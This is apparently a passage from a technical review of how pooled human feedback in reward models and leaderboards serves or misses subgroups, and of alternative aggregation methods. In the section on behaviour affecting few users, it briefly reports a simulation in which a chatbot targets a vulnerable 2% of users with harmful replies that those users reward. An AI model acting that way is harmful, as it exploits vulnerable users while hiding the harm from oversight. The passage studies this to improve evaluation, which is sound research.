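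Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, looked for score gaps between occupations. They gave eight reward models 2,000 abstracts from each of eight academic fields, such as physics and economics, each with a prompt asking for an abstract to match the paper's title. They assumed that a fair reward model would give all the fields the same average score. Every reward model's scores differed significantly between fields, with differences in at least 23 of the 28 pairs. The largest gap ranged from about 10% to 263% of the average score, depending on the model.

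These gaps are hard to interpret. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect training, and each field's abstracts are responses to different prompts, so a large gap between fields doesn't necessarily change what a language model learns. The percentages are even less meaningful because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, avoided this problem in their main test by comparing responses to the same prompt. They used rules to translate 1,843 examples from a standard reward-model benchmark into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They checked how often 17 reward models still scored the preferred response higher. Accuracy fell for all 17, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In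 one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave the higher score to a refusal in the original version, but to a reply that gave out a PIN in the translated one.

All 17 reward models also gave lower raw scores to the translated responses, but this may be partly because the translations were unnatural. Speakers of the dialect had rated one set of the translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. A weakness of this test is that the texts came without prompts. The loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm to these users than the lower scores are, although awkward translation could also have contributed to it.

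Averages can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading open reward models penalize racial and religious stereotypes but reward gender and occupational ones, and these biases partly cancel out in a total score. The reward models that penalized stereotypes most strongly even scored irrelevant responses above coherent stereotypical ones. A higher rank on standard benchmarks didn't predict less gender or occupational bias.

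### Finding the cause of a lean

None of these audits can separate the effect of pooled ratings from the effects of the pretraining text, a developer's written rules or AI-generated examples. The similarity between companies' models is especially hard to attribute to pooling, because the companies may share much of their pretraining data and train on text from one another's models. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't settle on a cause.

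*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides direct evidence that pretraining is one cause. It compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. The Llama group favoured words about agency (personal achievement and independence), while the Gemma group favoured words about communion (closeness to others). The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to words before they were turned into reward models. Training experiments point to other early causes. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT data determined most of a model's stances, and Liu and colleagues found that student models trained on a teacher model's arithmetic answers picked up a small part of its political leaning.

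The simplest way to narrow down the cause of a lean is to test one model at every stage of training. If the model already gives secular answers 90% of the time before it is trained on pooled ratings, those ratings didn't create the lean, although they may have strengthened it. This test requires saved copies from each stage. Models that have only had pretraining often don't answer questions properly, so researchers may have to compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers instead.

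A crossed experiment would separate pretraining from annotation more clearly. Researchers could take two base models and two groups of annotators, have both groups judge the same responses, and train all four combinations. Pretraining would be the main cause if models with the same base resembled each other whichever group supplied the labels, and annotation would be if models with the same labels resembled each other. To test the effect of pooling, researchers could also train each base model on both groups' labels combined and compare the result with a proportional mixture of that base's two group models. They would need to give every model the same number of labels and repeat the experiment with ordinary and deliberately varied candidate responses.

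Written rules and synthetic data need separate tests. To test the rules, researchers could ask the same people to judge the same responses with and without a company's guidelines. To test synthetic data, they could replace the AI-written examples with human-written ones on the same topics, or use teacher models with opposite leanings, as Liu and colleagues did.

Outside researchers could now run a small version of the crossed experiment, using open base models and the annotator records in Community Alignment. To explain why a particular commercial chatbot leans the way it does, they would still need its developer's intermediate models and training data.

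## Why average scores miss what happens to subgroups

A model can get better on average while getting worse for some users. Suppose one group supplies 90% of the ratings and another supplies 10%. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer to that of a fixed baseline model. This rate is 70% in the larger group and 30% in the smaller one, so the average is 0.9 · 70 + 0.1 · 30 = 66%. After further training, the rate rises to 75% in the larger group and falls to 20% in the smaller one. The average rises to 69.5%, and a developer who looked only at the average would release the new version.

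### Two ways to take an average

The 66% is a comparison-weighted average (also called a micro average), in which every comparison counts equally. A group-weighted average, or macro average, is the mean of the groups' means, so every group counts equally. In the example, the group-weighted average falls from 50% to 47.5%.

If the smaller group supplied 10% of the comparisons, the comparison-weighted average rises whenever the larger group gains more than a ninth of what the smaller group loses. If the smaller group supplied 1%, the larger group would only have to gain more than one ninety-ninth of that loss.

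The group-weighted average depends on how the groups are defined. If an analyst split the larger group into two halves with identical win rates, the average would be 56.7% both before and after training, instead of falling. Reporting the worst-served group's win rate avoids this problem, and here that rate falls from 30% to 20%.

Errors about different groups can also cancel out when their answers are pooled. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but a model asked to answer as each group chooses it 20% and 80% of the time. Both the people and the model choose the option 50% of the time overall, so the pooled results match perfectly even though the model is wrong by 60 points about each group. Weighting the groups equally doesn't prevent this, so the analyst has to compute each group's error before averaging.

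### Small groups in two preference datasets

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, looked for differences between groups that an average score hides in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured its preference margin, which is the log-probability of the response an annotator preferred minus that of the rejected one. A larger margin means the model favours the annotator's choice more strongly. They split the comparisons by the annotators' level of education and found that some groups had margins well above the average across all comparisons, while others were far below it. In both datasets, the groups with the fewest comparisons tended to fall below this average.

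This result is only weak evidence that large groups dominate training. The test used 425 randomly chosen comparisons per dataset, so a group that supplied 5% of them would have about 21. If three small groups were each equally likely to score above or below the average, all three would score below it one time in eight.

The margins also describe the model only after training. Some groups may have had lower margins from the start, for instance because they prefer longer responses, which language models generally give lower probabilities. To show that pooled training put small groups at a disadvantage, the researchers would need each group's margins before training, or its margins under a model trained on that group alone.

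### Disagreements that don't follow demographic lines

Breaking results down by education or age helps only if people's preferences differ by education or age. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied 100 disputed pairs from each of the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. The table shows how often each cause applied. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

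| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
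| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes have no obvious link to age, education or politics. People who want short answers may be a minority in every age group. A breakdown by age would then show every group equally satisfied, even if the model never gave a short answer.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and checked whether the scores distinguished contested pairs of responses, where annotators disagreed, from agreed ones. Ideally, the two responses in a contested pair would get similar scores. The reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed, and 80% when they disagreed. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident about agreed pairs as well as contested ones. On HelpSteer2,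 confidence was lower for contested pairs, but only by three or four points.

The comparison isn't quite even, because a pair counted as contested only if at least one annotator felt strongly about it, whereas annotators could all have mild preferences about an agreed pair. This may partly explain why the reward models were equally confident about both kinds of pair.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, did not show whether the model could distinguish pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the chance that a reward model's scores would mark a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Standard reward models scored between 44% and 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A version that predicts a range of scores for each response had the same accuracy on MultiPref as the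 standard model trained on majority labels, 66%, but scored 62% on the second measure.

### Language models as judges

Many developers have a language model judge which of two answers is better, because it is cheaper than asking people. Zhang and colleagues tested one such judge, using a prompt from the team behind Chatbot Arena. In the MultiPref dataset, the judge picked a winner rather than a tie for 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. In HelpSteer2, it did so for 57% of the pairs with disagreement and 65% of those with agreement.

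The judge also tended to favor certain kinds of responses on contested pairs. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, it picked the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked what the user meant.

The researchers then looked at WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real user requests. They used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts. For 21 of these, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge rated compliance higher every time. A developer might reasonably decide that its model should refuse whenever a sizeable minority of people would want it to. That model would lose on all 21 prompts, and its final score wouldn't show that people disagreed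 about them. The tests date from 2024, so current judges may rate such responses differently.

### Tests that use the majority's answer

Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, and a benchmark keeps only the majority label. The benchmark then counts a reward model as correct if it scores the first response higher, whether its scores imply a 60% preference or a 99% one, so ignoring the other 40% doesn't lower the model's accuracy.

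Keeping every label doesn't solve this if the benchmark still measures accuracy. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, a reward model that always picks the majority's favourite matches 60% of the labels, while one that picks each response in proportion to its support matches 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). The logistic loss used in training is a better test because it penalises overconfidence. For this pair, it averages 0.67 if the model predicts 60% support for the majority's favourite and 1.23 if it predicts 95%. Wu and Bodhwani suggest such checks wherever suitable human data exist.

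*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared a small open reward model's predictions with the guesses of three annotators, who estimated how many people in ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The correlation between guesses and predictions was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. Some of this gap arises because the reward model had not trained on some of the data. On the four datasets it had trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69, and with only about 100 pairs that difference could be due to chance.

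### Leaderboards as elections

Public leaderboards use pooled preferences to rank whole models. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, fits a single Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model one score. Gölz and colleagues point out that this effectively ranks models by the Borda rule. A developer who trains on pooled preferences and then checks the result on such a leaderboard therefore uses the same aggregation rule twice, so the check can't reveal what the rule leaves out.

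*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how two different populations can produce the same leaderboard, using an example with six models, A to F. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second population consists of ten equal groups whose rankings vary but all put F fourth. In both populations, users split 60 to 40 on every pair of models, in favour of the one nearer the start of the alphabet, so the leaderboard runs from A to F. If users try the top three models and keep the one they like best, everyone in the second population gets their favourite of all six, but 40% of the first population have to choose among the three they like least.

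Haghtalab and colleagues turn this into a test called local stability. A ranking fails the test if, for some k, more than 1/k of users prefer the same model outside the top k to every model in the top k. The divided population's ranking fails at k = 3, because 40% of users, which is more than a third, prefer F to A, B and C.

They applied the test to a simulation based on 140,000 LMArena votes, with 20 models and 20 clusters of users, one for each of the largest prompt categories. When users within a cluster were nearly identical, the standard ranking failed the test for the top four and top five models. When users varied more, it failed only for the top five, and when they varied widely, it passed in every case. Real users ask about many kinds of things, so treating each prompt category as a separate set of people probably exaggerates the divisions between users.

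Outsiders have few ways to check this with real voters. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), the LMArena votes it analyses are labelled with the language and type of task but not the voter's identity, so nobody can tell which votes came from the same person.

### Behaviour that affects few users

Averages are least informative about behaviour aimed at a small number of people. In one simulation, a chatbot targeted a vulnerable 2% of users with harmful replies. Those users rewarded the replies, so average satisfaction did not reveal the harm.

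Reviewers who read conversations and recognise harm would do better, but they could still miss it. If the chatbot gave harmful advice in half of its conversations with that 2%, then 1% of all conversations would be harmful. A random sample of 100 would contain no harmful conversations 37% of the time, and reviewers would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would find the problem much faster by oversampling users who seem vulnerable, but only if somebody already suspected which users to look at.

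### Whether rankings change from group to group

Several recent leaderboards break their results down by group. The largest study of this kind is HUMAINE, run by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each talked to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns, and said which was better. The study covered 28 models and 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country.

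Rankings varied between groups, most of all by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth. The overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also ranked first among older people in both countries.

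Petrova and colleagues note that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference could move one of them several places. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. If these had been spread evenly over the models, each model would have been in about 130 to 190 comparisons per group, and its win rate would have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

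HUMAINE provides little evidence about safety, since participants called 65% of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" a tie. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended conversations seldom reveal differences on this measure.

Scale, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a public leaderboard called SEAL Showdown with separate rankings by country, education, age and language. Scale Labs later added profession and found that it significantly affects the rankings. For coding, software engineers and non-experts preferred different families of models.

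But the professions also asked about different things. Engineers asked about infrastructure and security, while non-experts asked more about AI models and data tools. Participants in HUMAINE chose their own topics too. Both studies show that the best model for one group may not be the best for another, which is what a person choosing a model needs to know. They don't show that the groups would disagree about the same answers, which would require people from each group to judge identical responses.

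### Noise, coarse categories and false alarms

The main objection to subgroup results is statistical. If 30 of 50 people in a group prefer a model's answers, its win rate is 60%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 · √(0.60 · 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

or roughly 46% to 74%. The group might clearly favour the model or slightly favour its rival. Even this interval is too narrow if the 50 ratings came from five people who gave ten each. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's ratings, the 50 ratings carry about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the margin grows from 14 points to 19.

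A change in a group's win rate is harder to measure than the win rate itself. In the opening example, the smaller group's win rate fell from 30% to 20%. If 50 of its members had rated the old version and another 50 the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 7. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, a developer would need about 290 members of the group for each version. If the group makes up 10% of the population, the developer would have to recruit about 2,900 people at random for each version, or recruit from the group directly.

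Small samples can also make differences look larger than they are. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared each person's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, and the paper concludes that many users have fundamentally different preferences. But when the same votes were scored with Elo, another rating method, the rankings diverged much less. Random noise would also produce a correlation near zero, and each person's votes give little data on any one model. The discrepancy between the methods is a reason to suspect noise before concluding that users' preferences have almost nothing in common.

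Worst-group scores also exaggerate the gaps between groups. Suppose ten groups of 50 people all have a true win rate of 60%. Their measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten will be about 49% on average. A developer who compared that figure with the overall 60% would wrongly conclude that the model serves one group badly.

More comparisons produce more false alarms. Comparing 28 models in 22 groups takes 616 tests. At the conventional 5% level, about 31 would be significant even if every group had the same preferences. Stricter thresholds prevent most of these errors but make real effects harder to detect. If the developer with 290 people per version corrected for testing 22 groups, the chance of detecting the ten-point decline would drop from 80% to about 40%.

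HUMAINE uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where data are sparse. This stabilises the results but can understate a real problem. For example, a group of 50 might have a measured win rate of 30% when the overall rate is 66%. If groups typically differ from the average by about 10 points, partial pooling would raise that group's estimate to 41%. HUMAINE also adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't detect a preference found only among, say, older Black Republicans.

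Analysing such combinations directly leaves even fewer people in each cell. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalysed HUMAINE votes by ethnic group and could include only 15 models, because the others would have left too few comparisons. The smallest group supplied 1,392 votes, an average of at most about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs of models.

Broad categories reduce noise, but they group together people who want different things. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, women often disagreed with one another about toxicity. A good average score among women could hide a dissatisfied minority of women, just as the overall average can hide a dissatisfied group.

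These objections are reasons to collect more data and report the uncertainty, but they don't make the overall average a better guide to how a small group fares. If a study includes too few members of a group to show whether a model serves them well, researchers can't learn this from the overall score either.

### What an adequate report would contain

Wu and Bodhwani propose that a report should, at a minimum, state which people the claim is about, how the researchers sampled them, how they collected the judgments and candidate responses, how they obtained the model's answers, and which measure tests the claim. It should also give group sizes and uncertainty for any conclusion about subgroups.

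Given the problems above, researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results and disclose every comparison they made, including those that showed no difference. They should count annotators as well as ratings. All groups should judge some of the same responses, so that differences in taste don't get mixed up with differences in topic. Researchers should report results separately for pairs that annotators agreed on and pairs they disagreed on, since many disagreements don't follow demographic lines. To show how training affected a group, they should report that group's results from before and after training.

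The central table for the opening example might look like this if 3,000 people had each rated the old version once and another 3,000 had each rated the new one once.

| | People per version | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 2,700 | 70% | 75% | +5.0 (+2.6 to +7.4) |
| Smaller group | 300 | 30% | 20% | −10.0 (−16.9 to −3.1) |
| Comparison-weighted average | 3,000 | 66% | 69.5% | +3.5 (+1.3 to +5.7) |
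| Group-weighted average | 3,000 | 50% | 47.5% | −2.5 (−6.1 to +1.1) |

The smaller group clearly does worse, because the whole interval for its change lies below zero. The group-weighted average also falls, but its interval includes zero. A reader who saw only the two averages would therefore find solid evidence of an improvement, but none that any group did worse.

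## Tests of other ways to combine the feedback

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the single averaged score, and models trained on the same labels can give quite different answers depending on which one is used. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows what a language model would answer under six approaches. It assumes a base policy that is equally likely to give each response, a β of 10 for ordinary RLHF and no KL penalty for the other methods. The MaxMin-RLHF row also assumes that each group values its first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0.

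| What happens to the disagreement | Method | Answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged into one score | Ordinary RLHF | B about 95% of the time |
| Recorded as a spread of scores | Distributional preference learning | A or B, depending on how developers use the spread |
| Settled in favour of the worst-off group | MaxMin-RLHF | A a third of the time, B two thirds |
| Divided among several models | Pairwise calibrated rewards | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
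| Settled by head-to-head contests | Nash learning | Always A |
| Left to each user | Personalised models | A for the 60%, B for the 40% |

### Recording the disagreement

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their work on the Borda rule, gives each response a spread of scores. In one version, the reward model puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The predicted share of people who prefer y to z is

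P(y ≻ z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. Training adjusts both numbers to fit the labels. The other version predicts a probability for each of several fixed points on a scale.

Predicting a standard deviation as well as a mean lets the reward model fit splits that a single score can't. In the A, B, C example, an ordinary reward model wrongly predicts that a majority prefers B to A. Suppose A has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 100, while B and C have means of 3 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.7. The formula gives 60% for A over B, 61% for A over C and 99.9% for B over C, all close to the true shares.

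Siththaranjan and colleagues measure how much hidden context a dataset contains by dividing the variance of the means by the sum of that variance and the average s². The result, r², is 1 when the responses explain all the variation in scores. On Anthropic's data, the version with means and standard deviations gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both together. The version with fixed points gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, as expected. But 0.53 was the result for the mixed data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version.

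Developers can use the spread to find and examine contested responses. They can also score each response by a low percentile of its spread, which penalises responses that some people would rate very badly. On the mixed data, this scoring made the reward models less likely than an ordinary one to favour harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, but lowered their accuracy in judging helpfulness by about two percentage points.

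Ranking answers by a low percentile gives a minority something close to a veto. In the fitted example, the first percentile is about −205 for A, 1.4 for B and −1.6 for C. A therefore comes last even though most people rank it first, and it falls behind an answer that nobody ranks first. This may be acceptable when the minority objects on safety grounds, but it is hard to justify for a difference in taste. Ranking by the mean would put A first, so developers who record the disagreement still have to choose how to rank the answers.

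The size of the spread is also partly arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone can't determine it, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted shares unchanged. This doesn't affect r² or a ranking by percentiles if the multiplier is the same for every prompt. But people compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could in principle differ between prompts. A wider spread on one prompt would then not necessarily mean more disagreement than a narrower spread on another.

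Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which they call anchors. The labels record whether the response's value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, much like rating it bad, normal or good. If z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals the shares of people who put the response above each threshold, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people put a response above the low threshold while 50% put it above the high one. The response's mean and standard deviation are then both about 1. If the shares were 60% and 50%, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be about 4.

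On four datasets with conflicting preferences, Fang and colleagues found that anchors improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them. The datasets had no anchor ratings, so the anchors came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Such labels can set the scale, but they bring in the judge's biases and don't show how widely people's opinions vary.

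### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train one language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. To find the groups, the method starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's labels. It then refits each reward model to its own annotators' labels, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. During reinforcement learning, it computes the language model's average score under each group's reward model, and uses the reward model with the lowest average for the next update.

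In the A, B, C example, a model that always answered A would give the two groups values of 2 and 0, and one that always answered B would give them 1 and 2. Answering A a third of the time and B two thirds gives both groups an average of 1.33, and no other mixture gives the worse-off group a higher average. The result would be the same if the second group were 1% of the population instead of 40%.

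For their main test, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators with two opposed preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model correctly predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

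They then trained Tulu 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with those of the original. The table shows win rates averaged over three pairs of opposed groups.

| | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 56.6% | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| Second group | 57.2% | 52.9% | 45.4% |

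The last column makes MaxMin-RLHF look better than it should. The clustering used equal numbers of annotators from each group, so a comparison with the middle column is fairer. The second group's advantage there is about four points. Each test used only 50 prompts, and even an average over three tests has a margin of error of about eight points.

The clustering sorted every simulated annotator correctly, but there were only two kinds of annotator and the researchers had set the method to look for two. Real groups are much less uniform. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the labels favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. This conflict was easy to settle because one review can satisfy both groups.

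A deeper problem is that the method compares scores between groups. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores leaves that group's predicted choices unchanged, but it can change which group looks worst off. The result therefore depends on where the developers set each group's zero, which can't be determined from annotators' choices between responses. On the practical side, *MPO* (2025) criticises the method for unstable training and for the burden of fitting several reward models.

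### Keeping several models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward function with a small weighted set of reward functions, called an ensemble. Each function can then be used to train a separate language model. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first response higher should match the share of people who prefer it. They call this condition pairwise calibration.

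Two functions are enough to match the annotators exactly in the A, B, C example. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the responses A, B, C, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them B, C, A. The total weight in favour is 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for A over C and 1 for B over C, the same as the shares of annotators with those preferences. Halpern and colleagues measure the calibration error as the average squared difference between the weights and the shares. The error is zero here, compared with 0.11 for the best single ranking (A, B, C).

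An ensemble can provably bring the error down to ε with a number of functions proportional to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. But even for one prompt with exactly known shares, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless efficient algorithms also exist for a large class of notoriously hard problems.

Their practical method therefore builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. The first reward model learns from the share of annotators who preferred each response, not from a majority vote. Each later reward model learns from the remaining error, which is the true share minus the ensemble's current weight for that response. After each addition, the method recalculates all the weights.

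Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B for each of four datasets. On new prompts, the first two to four reward models often had a noticeably lower error than any single ranking could achieve, and using more than about six brought little further improvement.

That standard is easy to meet, because an ordinary reward model predicts shares in addition to a ranking. In the A, B, C example, its predictions have an error of 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the best single ranking. The ensemble's advantage should appear after strong training, when a single reward would make the language model give one answer nearly every time. Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train language models with the rewards.

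An ensemble that matches how people split on every pair of answers can also get their first choices wrong. In another earlier example, people split evenly on every pair of short, medium and long answers, even though medium was everybody's second choice. An ensemble that gave half its weight to a function ranking medium first would be perfectly calibrated for this population. If developers picked one of the ensemble's language models at random for each request, half the answers would be medium, which nobody ranks first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding this requires richer data, such as rankings of several responses.

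A small simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging with separate rewards more directly. It used 60 artificial raters, split equally between those who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers sorted the raters into three clusters by the responses they preferred, then fitted a simple reward model to each cluster and another to all the raters together.

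| | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Cluster labelled the majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First minority cluster | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second minority cluster | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The figures show how often each reward model predicted the raters' choices. The overall improvement is probably not due to chance, but the starting point was no better than guessing. The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. If the raters held out for testing supplied a quarter of the comparisons, each cluster's figure is based on about 80 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 11 points. The separate reward models also helped the majority, so the majority's gains under averaging can't have come simply at the minorities' expense. The simulation involved no language model training,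 so it can't show how the difference would affect a chatbot.

### Choosing at random

Majority preferences can form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people and three colours. Ana ranks them red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Whichever colour a model always gave, there would be another colour that two of the three people preferred to it.

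A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing at random, using a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average in head-to-head contests. In the example, each colour has a one-in-three chance. Any single colour put up against the lottery ties when the lottery picks the same colour, beats one of the other two colours two to one and loses to the other two to one, so it has no advantage on average.

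The lottery is less intuitive when the groups differ in size. Suppose 40% of people share Ana's ranking, 35% Bob's and 25% Carla's. Red now beats blue by 75% to 25%, a margin of 50 points, blue beats green by 30 points, and green beats red by 20. To balance the contests, each colour's probability must be proportional to the margin between the other two:

red : blue : green = 30 : 20 : 50

Red gains 0.20 · 50 = 10 points against blue and loses 0.50 · 20 = 10 points to green, so its net score is zero, as it is for the other two colours. The lottery therefore picks green half the time, although only 35% of people rank it first. Ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty would always pick red, which has the highest Borda score.

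Nash learning trains a language model towards such a lottery. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) starts with a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle. The language model then writes one response, and an opponent, which is a blend of the current language model and the base policy, writes another. The language model's reward is the predicted share of people who prefer its response. Training repeats these steps with new responses and an updated opponent.

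Without a KL penalty, and with a fixed set of responses to one prompt, Nash learning aims for the maximal lottery. Besides having a worst-case guarantee, it is more stable than reward maximisation. In an example from Munos and colleagues with three types of people, a different answer maximises the reward when one type's share falls from just above a third to just below it, but the Nash policy's probabilities change only slightly.

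The method randomises only when there is no outright winner. In the A, B, C example, A beats both B and C 60 to 40, so Nash learning without a KL penalty would always give A and ignore the other 40% of annotators. A 51% majority would have the same effect. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard following the majority as a merit, and it does prevent a compromise like B from beating the majority's favourite, but it doesn't protect minorities.

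Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, using a large language model to compare the results with each other and with an RLHF baseline. This test can show whether the training works, but not how the method treats groups that disagree. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible source of training instability in a simple version where the model competes against itself, and proposes a more stable version. Paraphrases can also cause problems. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues notes that exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are.

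### Adapting to the user

Personalised models avoid choosing one answer for everybody, but they have to learn what each user wants. Many methods need to know which labels came from the same annotator. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do without this information.

The method represents each behaviour as a list of numbers and, for every comparison, subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the chosen one's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. It keeps both ends of each direction, since one person may want more of something and another less. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the method weights each end by how well it predicts those answers. If one end gave the user's choices a typical probability of 0.8 and the opposite end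 0.2, the first would get four times the weight. The weighted sum is the user's personal reward function.

In simulated tasks such as driving and controlling a robot arm, the method predicted new users' preferences better than an earlier method that requires annotators' identities, and it took far fewer resources to train. The two methods produced about equally good behaviour. But these tasks have a few clearly defined goals, such as speed and avoiding collisions. The method also trains a separate policy for each user, which would take a lot of resources for a large language model.

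Another approach gives the reward model some of the user's past choices as input, so that it can adapt to that user without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that this can fail for some users even with unlimited examples. They add the time each choice took to the input, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They prove that this solves the problem in their model.

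Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer. Under their own assumptions about how people choose, ordinary logistic regression on enough of one person's choices would recover that person's preferences, so the obstacle is the simplified network rather than a lack of information in the choices. Response times would still help when a user has made only a few choices, although they also depend on reading speed and distractions.

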